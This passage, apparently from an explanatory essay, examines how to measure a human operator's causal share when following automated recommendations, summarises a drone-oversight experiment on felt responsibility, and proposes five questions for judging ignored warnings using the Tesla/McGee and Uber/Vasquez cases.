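H(X) is the uncertainty about what the operator will do, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's recommendation is known. The operator's share is 0 if the recommendation predicts the action perfectly, because the operator then adds nothing, and 1 if the recommendation does not help predict the action at all.

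Suppose software recommends stopping 100 drug orders and approving another 100. A doctor follows it 90% of the time in each group, so she stops 100 orders and approves 100. Someone who doesn't know the recommendation can only guess whether she will stop or approve an order, so H(X) is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Her share is therefore 47%.

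| How often the doctor follows the recommendation | H(X \| Y) | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The model can also predict the operator's share in advance if we assume that operators make the best use of the information they have. When a system is much more accurate than its operator, the best policy is nearly always to follow it, so the predicted share is small even if the job description gives the operator the final say. In two later laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer found that these predictions correlated strongly with participants' behaviour and with how responsible they felt. However, participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system.

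The measure doesn't show whether a contribution was good. A doctor who tossed a coin for every order would score 100%, and one who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would score 0%, because the software would still determine her actions completely. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so a low score doesn't excuse a particular one. A doctor with a share of 8% could still read "Stopped breathing after amoxicillin", understand it and prescribe the drug anyway.

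Legal fault depends on whether someone met the standard of care, and moral blame depends on what they knew, could have done and had reason to do. A doctor who approves everything the software suggests contributes nothing by the entropy measure, yet she may be negligent because she was supposed to check. The jury's figure of 67% for McGee was a judgment of his fault, so it can't be compared with a share of entropy. The measure is more useful before an accident. If a hospital's own data show that its doctors' share is 2%, the hospital can't credibly describe them as its main safeguard.

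How responsible people feel is a separate question. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left each participant six, four, two or one of six possible actions to choose from. In the last situation, every option led to a crash, and the participants then rated who was responsible.

Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible than everyone else. Having two choices instead of six made no significant difference. In the first nine situations, decisions were more accurate only when participants had a single option, so the design that improved safety also reduced the sense of responsibility. Participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Those who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible, so an organisation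 that narrows its operators' choices can't assume that anyone else will feel answerable instead. The participants weren't trained overseers, the crash had no real consequences, and the researchers didn't ask about the organisation that deployed the drone.

### Five questions about an ignored warning

The cases suggest five questions to ask before treating an ignored warning as the operator's fault. These questions aren't a legal test in any jurisdiction, but courts and investigators considered most of them in some form.

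| Question | McGee | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| Was the warning visible or audible? | The chimes were, but the notice about braking was only visual, and he never opened the manual | Not until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Was it credible? | Partly: the chimes responded to real inattention, but he could undo a strikeout by parking briefly | There was no earlier warning to believe |
| Was it timely? | The general reminders were, but the last alert was not | No |
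| Was it actionable? | "Keep your hands on the wheel" was, but no alert mentioned the junction | No, because she had no time to brake |
| Did the organisation allow the operator to act on it? | Nothing stopped him from braking, but Tesla let him restart Autopilot after each strikeout | She had the authority to brake, but Uber had removed her colleague and rarely checked on operators |

A "no" to any of these questions points to whoever controlled that part of the safeguard. The maker usually controls how visible and timely a warning is, while the hospital or employer controls staffing and whether people may stop work to check. Credibility often depends on both, because the maker chooses the default threshold and the hospital can change it. Citigroup's 711 messages did badly on the first question. The warning on RaDonda Vaught's vial did fairly well on it, but she worked in a hospital where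 overrides were routine. At Überlingen, the Tu-154's crew had a timely and actionable instruction, but their manual also gave priority to the controller, who was contradicting that instruction.

The answers determine only how much an ignored warning proves. Vasquez was at fault for not watching the road, even though she had no useful warning to ignore. McGee ignored many warnings, which counts heavily against him, but Tesla had also seen its warnings fail.

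Suppose the doctor overrides a prominent and specific warning about a real amoxicillin allergy. The answers to the first four questions are yes. The responsibility is mostly hers if the hospital gives her time to ask the patient about the allergy. But if the hospital schedules a patient every four minutes and reprimands doctors who fall behind, it shares the responsibility, and its appointment system is as important to the investigation as her decision to override the warning.
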